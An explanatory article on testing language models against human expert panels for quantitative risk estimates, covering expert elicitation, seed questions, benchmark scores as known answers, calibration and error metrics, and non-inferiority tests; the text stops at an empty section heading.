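# Comparing language models with human experts on forecasts that have known answers

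## Expert judgment in risk estimates and the use of questions with known answers

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining numerical estimates, with their uncertainty, from specialists. Risk analysts use it when they need a number that nobody has measured, such as how far radioactive material would spread after a reactor accident, or how much the ice sheets will add to sea level by 2100. In the last few years, some researchers have asked large language models such questions to see whether the models' estimates could replace those of experts. One test is to give experts and models questions with known answers and compare their errors. Risk analysts developed this test for human experts well before language models existed.

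### A question that no measurement answers

A risk model breaks a harmful event into steps and attaches a number to each. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) built one for a cybercrime group that attacks a large company. Its six components are the number of such groups, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at three successive stages, and the economic damage of a completed attack. The researchers asked experts only about the middle stage, the chance that the group develops and deploys working malware with help from a language model of a given ability. They defined that ability by the hardest task the model could solve on a standard test. They told the experts to assume that the group had access to the model and had already completed the earlier steps, and gave them a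 starting point of 25% for a group with no model. The experts estimated 30 to 35% for the models of early 2025, and 40 to 65% for a model that could solve even the hardest tasks on the test.

Nobody can check these figures. An analyst cannot give a language model to a hundred criminal groups, withhold it from a hundred others and compare how often they succeed. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that there is little data on harm traceable to the use of AI, so records of real attacks are of little help so far. Researchers can run trials in which people attempt a task with and without AI assistance, but these are expensive, and their results apply to one model and go out of date quickly. Even the 25% starting point came from professional forecasters, not from a count of attacks.

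The outcome of a single attack also cannot show whether its chance of success had been 30% or 60%. Cooke and Goossens (1999), in *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment*, advise analysts to ask experts for a count rather than ask directly for a probability, because nobody can observe a probability. For example, analysts could ask how many of a million pumps of a given type would fail before 1,000 hours of continuous service. One could rephrase the malware question in the same way, asking how many of 1,000 such groups would succeed. That would make the question clearer, but the answer would be no easier to measure because the 1,000 groups do not exist.

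Cooke and Goossens's later review of their work, *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (2008), reserves expert judgment for quantities that cannot practically be measured but for which relevant theories and measurements exist. This excludes the speed of light, which physicists have already measured, and the inclinations of a god, on which there is no scientific expertise. It includes the toxicity of a substance for humans, which scientists could measure in principle but for obvious reasons do not, because they have measurements for other species.

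### The Delphi procedure and what it costs

Engineers and scientists use informal judgment all the time. Expert elicitation differs in being formal, structured and well documented, according to *Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation* (Kotra, Lee and colleagues, 1996), a guidance document of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It usually involves three kinds of people. Subject-matter experts supply the estimates. A "normative" expert, trained in statistics and decision analysis, structures the exercise and teaches the others to express their beliefs as probabilities. A generalist, who knows how the results will be used, steers the questions towards that use.

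The best-known form is the Delphi study, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes how such a study usually proceeds. In the first round, every expert receives the same briefing material and, working alone, writes down an estimate and the reasons for it. A facilitator then circulates an anonymized summary of where the experts agree and disagree, including the reasons given for outlying answers. In the next round, the experts read the summary and revise or keep their estimates. The rounds continue until the answers settle.

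For the malware question, Murray and colleagues used a modified version of this procedure, the IDEA protocol (for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), in a two-hour online workshop. The experts worked in two groups and had 15 minutes for each of five levels of AI ability: seven and a half to read the material and enter a first estimate, five to see and discuss their colleagues' estimates, and two and a half to enter a final one. The discussion was meant to share evidence and clarify the question, not to reach consensus, and the researchers then averaged the final answers. Even so, they had to exclude the responses of two experts after finding that both had misread the question.

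Cooke and Goossens' more basic objection was that early Delphi studies collected a single number from each expert, which doesn't show how unsure the expert is. This matters because analysts consult experts precisely when the uncertainty is large. More recent protocols ask for a range. In the risk-modelling method of Murray, Barrett and colleagues, for example, each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, and states how confident they are that the truth lies between the two bounds.

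Eliciting expert judgments takes time and people. Lorenz and Fritz say a three-round study typically takes three to four months, and each expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour. Recruitment can be difficult even for a short exercise. The organizers of the two-hour malware workshop sent twenty invitations, and seven experts answered every question. Cooke and Goossens's procedures guide recommends a panel of about eight experts, an individual session of two to three hours with each, and joint training beforehand. That training lasted two days in the European and American nuclear project from which much of the guide derives.

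The largest example is NUREG-1150, the NRC's assessment of severe accident risks at five American nuclear power plants, published in final form in 1990. Kotra and colleagues trace the NRC's formal use of expert elicitation in risk assessment to this project, which began in the mid-1980s. The NRC had little or no operating data on some of the important events, and the conference paper *Expert opinion in risk analysis* explains that many of the phenomena were too rare or too severe to settle by experiment. The analysts used formal elicitation only for the issues they expected to contribute most to the risk. Hora and Iman (1989) list its principles, which included choosing experts with diverse opinions and using current methods to elicit probabilities. After critical peer reviews of the first draft, the NRC made the process more rigorous, with nine steps. According to Lorenz and Fritz, several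 hundred experts estimated hundreds of parameters over a number of years.

A nuclear regulator can justify such an effort for plants that run for decades. AI systems change much faster, and a panel that takes four months may well deliver its estimates after the developer has replaced the system. Meanwhile, demand for numerical risk estimates is growing. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on the developers who sign it to estimate and model systemic risks by "state of the art" methods. They add that the Code does not define these methods and that specialists have not agreed on them either. Slow panels and urgent demand explain much of the interest in using language models as estimators.

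### Testing experts on known answers

Even an expensive panel can be wrong, and if the quantities it estimates can't be observed, nobody would notice. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, designed his elicitation method to address this. Among the questions of interest, the analyst includes others whose true values the analyst knows, or will learn before the study ends, but the experts don't know. These are called seed questions or seed variables. Given the limits on expert judgment described above, a problem suits experts only if related experiments or measurements exist, and questions about those can test the experts.

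In their 2008 review, Cooke and Goossens write that seed questions measure how well each expert judges uncertain quantities, let the analyst give better performers more weight in the combined estimate, and test the combined estimate itself. The review covers 45 panels with 521 experts. In one panel, on the movement of radioactive material through soil, all four experts did badly on the 31 seed questions, and so did every combination of their answers. A second look at the data produced no satisfactory explanation, and Cooke and Goossens attributed the result to the panel's small size and bad luck. Without the seed questions, the panel's other 213 sets of estimates would have seemed as reliable as any other panel's.

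The 1999 procedures guide suggests between 10 and 30 seed questions for a study. It ranks questions from the experts' own field above those from a neighbouring one, and predictions, whose true value does not exist yet, above "retrodictions", whose true value exists but is unknown to the expert. The highest-ranked questions are also the hardest to find. In a study of real-estate risk, for instance, the investment firm wanted to know about the rents of its own buildings, but the seed questions concerned published indices of office rents in large Dutch cities.

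Questions used to test experts must come from their own field, because general knowledge is a poor guide to expertise. In one experiment, teachers at a technical training institution did significantly better than their students on technical questions but no better on general ones. A panel of engineers' wrong answers about the population of a Polish city are therefore little evidence about their engineering judgment. Cooke and Goossens advise against disclosing the source of the data during the session, since specialists in a small field tend to know about one another's current experiments.

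The method assumes that people who do well on the seed questions also do well on the rest. In 1999 Cooke and Goossens wrote that they had no direct proof of this for retrodictions from neighbouring fields, and in 2008 they still treated the general question as open.

A language model that supplies estimates for a risk model can also answer seed questions, and large errors on them would be a reason to distrust its other answers. Lorenz and Fritz explicitly take the position that failure on verifiable quantities disqualifies an estimator, while success is evidence in its favour but not proof. With a human panel, it may be enough to choose a measurement that the experts are unlikely to have seen. Keeping the answers secret is harder with a language model, because any published answer may have been in the enormous body of text it learned from.

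### Benchmark scores as known answers

Much of the recent work takes its known answers from AI benchmarks. A benchmark is a standardised set of tasks on which researchers compare AI systems. A system's score is the share of tasks it solves, so a system that solves 7 tasks out of 40 scores 17.5%. In computer security, the systems tested are usually agents, which are language models with software that lets them run commands and use tools.

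Three security benchmarks recur in this literature. Cybench consists of 40 professional-level "capture the flag" tasks, competition puzzles in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text. BountyBench covers 25 real software systems with 40 known flaws for which companies had offered rewards, and scores agents separately on finding, exploiting and repairing the flaws. CyberGym covers 1,507 known vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects, and an agent's score is the share it can demonstrate.

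Published scores on these tests suit the purpose because they are public, exact and numerous enough for statistical analysis. Lorenz and Fritz assembled 73 results from the three benchmarks. All the scores lie on a scale from 0 to 100%, which avoids a problem Cooke and Goossens raised about point estimates, that an error in kilograms cannot be added to an error in dollars. The results also vary enough to be hard to guess. On BountyBench, the coding agent Claude Code (running an early-2025 model) found 5% of the flaws, exploited 57.5% and repaired 87.5%. Analysts can also compare the results' publication dates with a model's training cutoff.

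Finally, the subject is close to that of the risk model. Murray and colleagues used five Cybench tasks to define the attacker's AI system in the malware question. These tasks had taken the fastest human team between seven minutes and five and a half hours.

However, a score measures how an agent did on a fixed set of tasks, while an attacker's success also depends on the defenders, the attacker's skill and much else. Under the procedures guide, a published score counts as a retrodiction, and for a question about criminals it arguably comes from a neighbouring field. That would put it in the class of seed questions that Cooke and Goossens rate lowest, though they permit its use.

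### Forecasts, recorded values and unobservable quantities

People discussing whether language models "can forecast" often treat three different tasks as one. The tasks are easy to confuse because each produces a number and the same AI agent can be involved in all three.

Suppose a developer is about to release a new agent that nobody has run on Cybench. An estimate of its score is a forecast, because the score does not exist yet and no person or model can have seen it. Once someone runs the test, anyone can compute the estimate's error.

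Suppose instead that the score has been on the benchmark's website for a year, and an analyst asks someone to estimate it without looking it up. The error is calculated the same way, but a small error now has more than one possible explanation. The estimator may have reasoned well about the agent's abilities, or may remember the score. If the analyst supplied the scores of similar agents, the estimator may also have come close by picking a number between them. Because the value is already on record, it would be an overstatement to call this forecasting rather than estimation.

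The chance that a criminal group succeeds with the help of that same agent cannot be observed. Lorenz and Fritz describe such a quantity as a rate that holds under stated assumptions, for example about the attacker's skill or the target's defences. If the assumptions change, so does the rate, and any actual attack is compatible with a wide range of rates. A forecaster who says 70% on many separate events can at least check whether about seven in ten of them happened, but an analyst who estimates the malware probability has no such series of outcomes. A good record on events that resolve, whether a person's or a model's, is therefore only indirect evidence about estimates in a risk model.

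Some answers that are unknown when experts make their estimates become known later. In the Dutch real-estate study, the firm could look up the rents a year afterward. People will also eventually measure sea level in 2100. But the experts in the ice-sheet study that Lorenz and Fritz reproduced gave estimates for two stipulated paths of warming, and the climate will follow at most one of them, so at least one set of estimates can never be checked against measurements.

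## How the comparison is designed and scored

When comparing experts with language models, calculating the scores is easier than designing the test. A badly worded question, or giving one side more background information, can create a gap in scores that is unrelated to their judgment.

### Choosing questions and fixing their answers

The analyst starts from the quantity the risk model needs and looks for measured quantities close to it. In *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance*, Colson, Megiddo and colleagues (2019) asked experts how common antibiotic resistance would be in four European countries up to 2026. They took their ten seed questions from European surveillance data, so the seed questions and the forecasts dealt with the same kind of figure. They also warned the experts about flaws in those data, for example that the reporting laboratories may differ from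 year to year, and asked them to allow for these flaws in their ranges. For criminals' use of AI, the nearest available figures are often scores on security benchmarks.

Next, the analyst writes down which published figure will count as the truth, because the same model can have several scores on the same benchmark. For example, ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules an AI agent has to work out for itself. In September 2026 its organizer, ARC Prize, published two headline scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differed because of the harness, the software that runs the model and passes its moves to the game. In the Standard harness, the model carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's internal reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. According to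 ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness shows how models compare through one minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter harness shows how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it.

Scores also varied with the amount of reasoning the testers allowed. Across six settings, they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the Standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% in the other. A question about "GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3" therefore has twelve published answers. An estimate of 70% would be about 7 points off one headline score and 30 points off the other.

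OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also improved, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, when OpenAI's engineers retained the model's reasoning and condensed its history. OpenAI benefits from the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra show a similar effect. News reports mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* later explained that the two figures came from different harnesses and that the outlet had made the same comparison itself. A usable forecasting question specifies the version of the benchmark, the set of tasks, the harness, the reasoning setting, and the source and date of the figure that will settle it.

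The quantity being forecast must also be worded carefully. Lorenz and Fritz repeated an expert study of ransomware with two panels of five simulated experts, each panel running on a different language model. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who pay hand over $550,000 on average. The quantity to estimate was the mean ransom across all successful attacks. The human experts started from $550,000, while four of the five members of each model panel started from $165,000, which is 30% of that sum and arguably the more literal answer. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, all ten first estimates for the weakest AI system came within 6% of $550,000, which showed that the threefold gap had come from different readings of the question.

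### Briefing both groups and collecting their estimates

If the models see a table of other agents' scores and the experts do not, part of the difference in their errors may come from the table. In Lorenz and Fritz's benchmark test, a panel of models estimated one agent's result from descriptions of the agents and all the other results. A fair comparison would give human experts the same descriptions and results, but only models answered these questions.

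The draft paper *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compares language models with people at predicting which technology projects would raise more money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The models and 346 managers compared pairs from a set of thirty projects, using the same information, and three investors with business degrees ranked all thirty. The projects had started after every model's training cutoff, and their campaigns were still running, so nobody could know the results. When the outcomes are already recorded, the analyst has to check separately for contamination.

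The three investors worked under supervision and without technology. This precaution is worth copying, because experts who answer from home can consult a language model, and their answers may then reflect the model's forecasts rather than their own.

Human and simulated experts should follow similar procedures as well as receive matching briefings. Jackson and colleagues recommend putting simulated experts through a structured process like the one used for people, such as a Delphi study, so that the analyst can compare first estimates with first estimates and final ones with final ones. Each participant should give an estimate and a range before seeing anyone else's, and the analyst should keep these first answers. In one of the ransomware panels, only one simulated expert read the question as intended and started from $550,000. After reading the group summary, it cut its estimate from $575,000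 to $275,000, giving as its reason that the first figure was an outlier. An analyst with only the final answers would not have known that any panelist had read the question correctly.

Colson and colleagues interviewed their experts individually, began with three training questions, and asked for the reasoning behind each answer, partly to catch such misreadings. Researchers can ask a language model for its reasons too, but these may be incomplete. For one of the two models in the ransomware study, the $165,000 starting point appeared only in its reasoning traces, not in the written reasons it gave the panel.

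### Measuring the errors

Suppose there are n questions, and that for question i the estimate is eᵢ and the true value tᵢ. The mean absolute error is the average distance between them:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |eᵢ − tᵢ|

For benchmark scores, the mean absolute error (MAE) is in percentage points. An MAE of 5 means the estimates miss by 5 points on average, in either direction.

Many studies also report the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely estimates and true values follow a straight line:

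r = Σ (eᵢ − ē)(tᵢ − t̄) / √[Σ (eᵢ − ē)² × Σ (tᵢ − t̄)²]

Here ē and t̄ are the averages of the estimates and the true values. The correlation is 1 if the points lie exactly on any rising line and 0 if they show no linear relation, so estimates with a large, constant bias can still correlate highly with the true values. In the next example, five agents have true scores of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50%.

| Estimates (%) | Pattern of error | Correlation | MAE (points) |
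|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 35, 45, 55, 65 | always 15 too high | 1.00 | 15 |
| 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 | always half the true score | 1.00 | 15 |
| 14, 16, 34, 36, 54 | 4 too high or too low in turn | 0.96 | 4 |

The third estimator has the lowest correlation but is by far the most useful to a risk analyst. A perfect correlation is enough to rank the agents, but a risk model requires accurate probabilities. Errors in those probabilities also compound across the stages of an attack. If an attack has three stages, each with a true success chance of 25%, the chance of completing all three is about 1.6%. An estimator who is 15 points too high at each stage arrives at 6.4%, about four times the true chance.

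Such biases do occur. Colson and colleagues describe an earlier statistical projection of antibiotic resistance in 18 European countries. It overestimated the rate at the end of the period in 17 of them.

Another choice is whether to score individuals or panels. If two experts estimate 20% and 60% and the truth is 40%, each is 20 points off, but their average is right. The error of an average is never larger than the average of the individual errors, and it is usually smaller. A study that compares the average of five model runs with individual experts therefore favours the models. If the model would be used in place of a panel, the right comparison is the panel's combined estimate.

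For events that either happen or do not, the estimate is a probability pᵢ and the outcome oᵢ is 1 or 0. The usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Lorenz and Fritz apply the score to benchmarks by treating every task as a separate event with the same estimated probability. If an agent solves a share q of the tasks and the estimate is p, the average score over the tasks is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Only the second term reflects the estimator's error. For an agent that solves 40% of its tasks, a perfect estimate scores 0.24 and an estimate that is 10 percentage points off scores 0.25. Brier scores from different sets of questions are therefore not comparable, and even on the same set, a small difference in score may reflect an error of many percentage points.

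The expected calibration error (ECE) compares estimates with results in groups. The analyst sorts the estimates into bins, for instance 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on, and compares the average estimate p̄ₖ in each bin k with the share q̄ₖ of tasks that the agents in it solved:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) |p̄ₖ − q̄ₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of tasks counted in bin k, and N is the total number of tasks. Errors within a bin can cancel out. For example, if two agents are estimated to score 32% and 38% but actually score 38% and 32%, the ECE is zero even though both estimates are off by 6 points.

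Chance also affects the ECE, because an agent's score on 40 tasks would vary somewhat even if its ability were known exactly. Lorenz and Fritz simulated a perfectly calibrated panel to measure the ECE that this noise alone would produce. The upper end of the 95% range was 3.7 to 4.8 points on BountyBench and Cybench, which have 40 tasks or flaws each, and 0.6 points on CyberGym, which has 1,507. An ECE of 3 points could therefore be due to chance on Cybench but would be clear evidence of miscalibration on CyberGym.

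### A simple baseline

Whether an average error of 5 points is good depends on how much the scores vary. If every agent scores between 40 and 50%, anyone who always answers 45% will miss by at most 5 points. The analyst therefore adds a baseline, a mechanical rule that uses no expertise, and scores it on the same questions. Lorenz and Fritz's baseline predicted each agent's score as the average of the other agents' scores, and it missed by 20 points on Cybench.

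How an estimator compares with a simple baseline depends on which baseline is used. Claude Code repaired 87.5% of the flaws in BountyBench. Predicting its score from the average of the other nine agents, 54%, would have missed by 33 points. But two of the nine are also commercial coding agents, and both scored 90%, so copying the score of the most similar agent would have missed by 2.5 points. An estimator may beat the average only because it uses the similarity between agents, so it makes sense to report at least one baseline that uses it too.

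When a series of past values is available, the natural baseline is a statistical forecast. Colson and colleagues fitted several standard forecasting models to the resistance data and found that they often disagreed with one another and with the experts, so choosing any one of them as the baseline would have been arbitrary. Simple baselines can also be hard to beat. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* scored epidemic forecasting models with Cooke's method, which measures the quality of stated ranges, and only two models did better than the baseline.

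### Cooke's calibration score

In Cooke's method, the expert gives three numbers for each question. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the first, a 50% chance that it lies below the second, and a 95% chance that it lies below the third. These three numbers, called quantiles, divide the possible values into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, then over many questions 5% of the true values should fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the two middle bins, and 5% in the highest.

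The calibration score measures how well the actual shares fit these expected ones. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the calculation. Let sₖ be the actual share of true values in bin k, pₖ the expected share and N the number of questions. The mismatch is

I(s; p) = Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)

with an empty bin counting as zero. The analyst multiplies it by 2N and looks up the result in the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least this large by chance.

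Suppose the four bins contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of ten true values, which are shares of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. Each outer bin contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05), or 0.069, and each middle bin contributes 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45), or −0.047. The sum is 0.044. Multiplying it by 20 gives a statistic of 0.89, and the p-value is about 0.83. With counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3, the sum is 0.75, the statistic is 15.0, and the p-value is about 0.002. That expert's ranges were far too narrow, since six of the ten true values fell outside them when only about one should have.

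| True values in the four bins | What happened | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | close to the expected shares | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | ranges caught everything | 0.55 |
| 0, 0, 9, 1 | every median too low | 0.003 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | ranges too narrow | 0.002 |

The third row shows that the score also detects a constant bias, even when nine of the ten ranges contain the truth. One weakness, shown in the second row, is that someone who gives very wide ranges and misses nothing still scores quite well on ten questions.

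The score also depends on the number of questions. If the shares are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, ten questions give a p-value of 0.10 and forty give about 0.00002, although the expert is equally overconfident in both cases. A model can answer hundreds of questions in an afternoon, so an analyst comparing its score with an expert's should use only the questions that both answered.

### The information score and performance weights

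To penalize needlessly wide ranges, Cooke added an information score. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains all the experts' quantiles and the true value, and extends it by 10% on each side. If bin k takes up a share rₖ of this interval, the expert's information on the question is

Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ)

and the information score is the average over all questions. It is zero for an expert who spreads the probability evenly over the whole interval, and it rises as the ranges narrow. Suppose the interval runs from 0 to 100. Quantiles of 10, 30 and 60 give a score of 0.41, and quantiles of 20, 30 and 45, a range half as wide, give 0.98.

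An expert's weight in the combined estimate is proportional to the product of the two scores. Suppose the first of these experts had counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1, the second had counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3, and each expert's information score was the same on every question. The products are 0.34 and 0.0018, so the first expert gets 99.5% of the weight. Halving the width of the ranges roughly doubled the second expert's information score, but the missed values lowered the calibration score by a factor of more than 400. The method is designed so that calibration affects the weight more than information does. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, on a World Health Organization study of foodborne disease, describes the information score as "slow" because large changes in an expert's quantiles alter it only modestly.

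An expert whose calibration score is below a cut-off gets no weight. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined estimate the highest product of calibration and information. Colson and colleagues explain that the method needs a cut-off to reward honesty, because experts then maximize their expected weight in the long run by stating what they really believe.

In their 2008 review, Cooke and Goossens compared panels that used these weights with unweighted panels. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the review tested the weights on the same seed questions that had set them, and measured success with the same product of scores. Both choices favour the weighted panels. To correct for this, later studies have set the weights on some of the seed questions and tested them on the others.

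The formulas can be applied to language models as well as to human experts. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) uses Cooke-style weights to combine several language models and finds that the weights help most when some of the models are unreliable in particular subjects. An analyst could in principle weight experts and models in the same panel instead of choosing between them.

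### Turning "can replace" into a test

If a model's mean absolute error is 1 point lower than the experts', the difference could be due to chance. A model that is slightly less accurate than the experts but costs almost nothing might also be good enough. The analyst therefore has to decide how much loss of accuracy is acceptable, then use a non-inferiority test to check whether the data rule out a larger loss.

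For each question, the analyst subtracts the expert's absolute error from the model's, so a negative difference favours the model. A question that is hard for everyone raises both errors, and the subtraction largely cancels this effect. If the differences over n questions have an average d̄ and a standard deviation s, the standard error of the average is s/√n. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the same formula for comparing two models on shared questions. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side of d̄ (slightly more when n is small), and the model passes if the whole interval lies below the margin.

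If the average difference is −1 point, the standard deviation is 8 and the margin is 2 points, forty questions give a standard error of 1.26 and an interval from about −3.6 to 1.6. The model passes because the data are hard to reconcile with a loss of 2 points or more, but they do not show that it is better than the experts, since the interval includes zero. With ten questions, the same average and standard deviation give an interval from −6.7 to 4.7, so the model might be much better than the experts or unacceptably worse. The lack of a significant difference does not show that the two are equally good.

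Based on these numbers, a study needs about 58 questions to give the model an 80% chance of passing if its true advantage is 1 point, and about 128 if the model and the experts are equally accurate. Few expert panels answer that many. The 10 to 30 seed questions in a typical Cooke study are enough to identify a badly calibrated expert but often too few to establish that a model is nearly as accurate as a panel.

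The analyst must choose the margin before seeing the results. Otherwise, anyone who wants the language model to pass can pick a margin just above the upper end of the interval. The margin should depend on how the estimates will be used. If a difference of 2 percentage points would not change any decision based on the risk model, a 2-point margin is defensible. Even that may be too wide if the risk model multiplies several estimates, especially when a probability is small. An error of 2 points is minor in an estimate of 50% but would double an estimate of 2%.

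### Why questions from one benchmark are not independent

The interval for forty questions assumes that each question adds separate information, but questions from a single benchmark do not. In the BountyBench data that Lorenz and Fritz used, two of the ten agents run Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two others run OpenAI's o3. Someone who overrates one of these models will probably overrate both agents built on it. Each agent also supplies three results, all based on the same 40 flaws. Each result is the one to be estimated in one question and serves as evidence in all the others, so one odd result can distort many estimates.

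*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the clustered standard error, a correction from the social sciences. The analyst groups related questions and, for every pair within a group, multiplies the two scores' deviations from the overall average. To get the square of the clustered standard error, the analyst adds up these products, counting each pair twice, divides the total by n², where n is the number of questions, and adds the result to the square of the ordinary standard error. The products roughly cancel when results within a group are unrelated, so the standard error barely changes, but when the results are identical, each group counts as a single question.

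If the forty questions form eight groups of five, and the differences within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error rises from 1.26 to 1.88. The interval becomes roughly −4.8 to 2.8, so the model no longer passes. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the correction is unreliable with only eight groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual intervals when there are fewer than a few hundred questions, and favours a Bayesian model of the groups when questions are clustered.

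Cooke's calibration score has the same problem. If a new harness raised every agent's score, every estimator might guess too low on every question, and Cooke's score would count that one surprise many times. Calleo found in simulations that the standard calculation rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. His baseline estimates imply that, in three real social science studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

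Adding more questions of the same kind helps only up to a point. Under Calleo's assumptions, if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of questions provides no more information than about 15 independent ones. An analyst with a fixed budget should therefore spread the questions over several benchmarks and subjects. The 73 results that Lorenz and Fritz assembled are all in computer security, so they provide considerably less information than 73 independent questions would.

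### Tests of agreement

All these measures require a true value. Researchers have also proposed tests of whether a model can replace people that don't need one. The best known is the alternative annotator test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror designed for annotation (labelling or rating texts and images) in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025).

The test needs at least three people who have labelled the same 50 to 100 items. The analyst leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the model or that person comes closer to the others' labels on each item. The model "wins" against that person if it is closer significantly more often, after an allowance for its lower cost. If the model wins against at least half of the people, the test supports replacing them with it. Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine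 of them.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor, drops the requirement that the same people label every item. It replaces one human label per item with the model's and tests whether agreement within the group falls by more than a set margin, which by default allows disagreement to grow by at most 10%. In the paper's trials, models passed in 35% of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 47% with the best instructions for each.

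Calderon and colleagues assume that no true labels are available, so they use closeness to the other annotators as a proxy for accuracy. When annotators share a mistake, the answer closest to theirs can be less accurate than one further away. Suppose an agent's true score is 60%, three experts estimate 30, 35 and 40%, and two models answer 35% and 58%. The alternative annotator test compares a model with each expert in turn, by how close each is to the other two experts. The first model is closer than the experts who said 30% and 40%, and ties with the one who said 35%. The second model is further away than every expert. If this pattern held over all the questions, the first model would pass the test and the second would fail, although the first is off by 25 points and the second by 2.

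Language models and experts could plausibly make the same mistakes, because the models learn from text that experts wrote and often from the same reports that the experts read. In an earlier study, Csaszar and another group of colleagues found a correlation of 52% between a language model's ratings of start-up pitches and those of venture capitalists. The Kickstarter paper acknowledges that such agreement could reflect shared biases, which is why it scores forecasts against the sums actually raised.

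Agreement with people is the right standard for some tasks, such as rating how polite a message sounds, because people's judgment defines the correct answer. An estimate of a benchmark score or the cost of a failure is right or wrong whatever experts think. For a quantity that can't be observed, such as an attacker's chance of success, agreement with experts is often the only direct comparison available. Lorenz and Fritz therefore treat such agreement as supporting evidence, but they do not disqualify a model for disagreeing with a panel, since the panel may be wrong.

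## Three views on replacing experts with models

Some researchers would use panels of language models to supply the numbers in a risk model, some would keep using human experts, and some would combine the two. Almost all have reservations about their own view. The strongest advocates of language model panels make only limited claims for them, and the paper that sets out the objections most fully does not call for excluding language models.

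### Model panels in place of expert panels

Lorenz and Fritz make the most detailed case for replacement. In their procedure, people only specify the problem, and language models play every role in a Delphi study, including the mediator who summarizes the first round. Their argument starts with the cost of human panels. A risk model can have hundreds of interdependent parameters, too many to convene a panel for each one. Small organizations cannot afford even a single panel, so without a language model's estimate they may have no structured estimate at all.

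Lorenz and Fritz's reported runs used 3,715 calls to commercial models and cost about $530, or about $1,200 with preliminary and discarded runs. Repeating the malware study with five simulated experts on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 took five minutes and cost $1.69, whereas a full human Delphi study takes months. The ransomware study, with ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, took about eleven minutes per model and cost $11 on GPT-5.1 and $76 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. These sums exclude the researchers' time and the work of the original teams, who had already built the risk models and written the questions.

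Low cost also makes it possible to repeat a study. A human panel's report records its members' views at one time, and there is rarely money to reconvene them when the evidence changes. Lorenz and Fritz added ice-loss measurements made since 2018 to the briefing and reran the ice-sheet study on GPT-5.1. The simulated panel's median estimates of the ice sheets' contribution to sea level fell by 11 to 28%. For the year 2300 under strong warming, the median fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. Lorenz and Fritz claim only that a simulated panel can take in evidence that arrives after the original study, not that the new figures are closer to the truth. The simulated experts also started afresh, whereas people asked a second time tend to stay close to their first answers.

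The third advantage they see is that analysts can inspect a model panel. An analyst can remove one piece of evidence and see whether the estimate moves, or rerun the question with different wording, which is how Lorenz and Fritz traced the threefold gap in the ransom estimates to an ambiguous briefing. But written reasons do not always explain a number. In the ransomware study, the human experts and model panels also estimated how many criminal groups would attack if they had the most capable AI system described, given a starting figure of 10. The median answer was 27 from the GPT-5.1 panel, 30 from the human experts and 175 from the Opus panel. Both model panels cited the same kinds of limits, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, so their reasons did not explain why one figure was six times the other.

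Lorenz and Fritz claim that models can estimate specified quantities from a supplied briefing. People still have to decide which attacks to study, divide them into steps, define each quantity and assemble the evidence. Their main evidence is that panels run on the two commercial models missed benchmark scores by about 5 or 6 percentage points on average. They advise checking estimates more closely when they involve distant dates or open-ended counts.

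### Reasons to keep human experts

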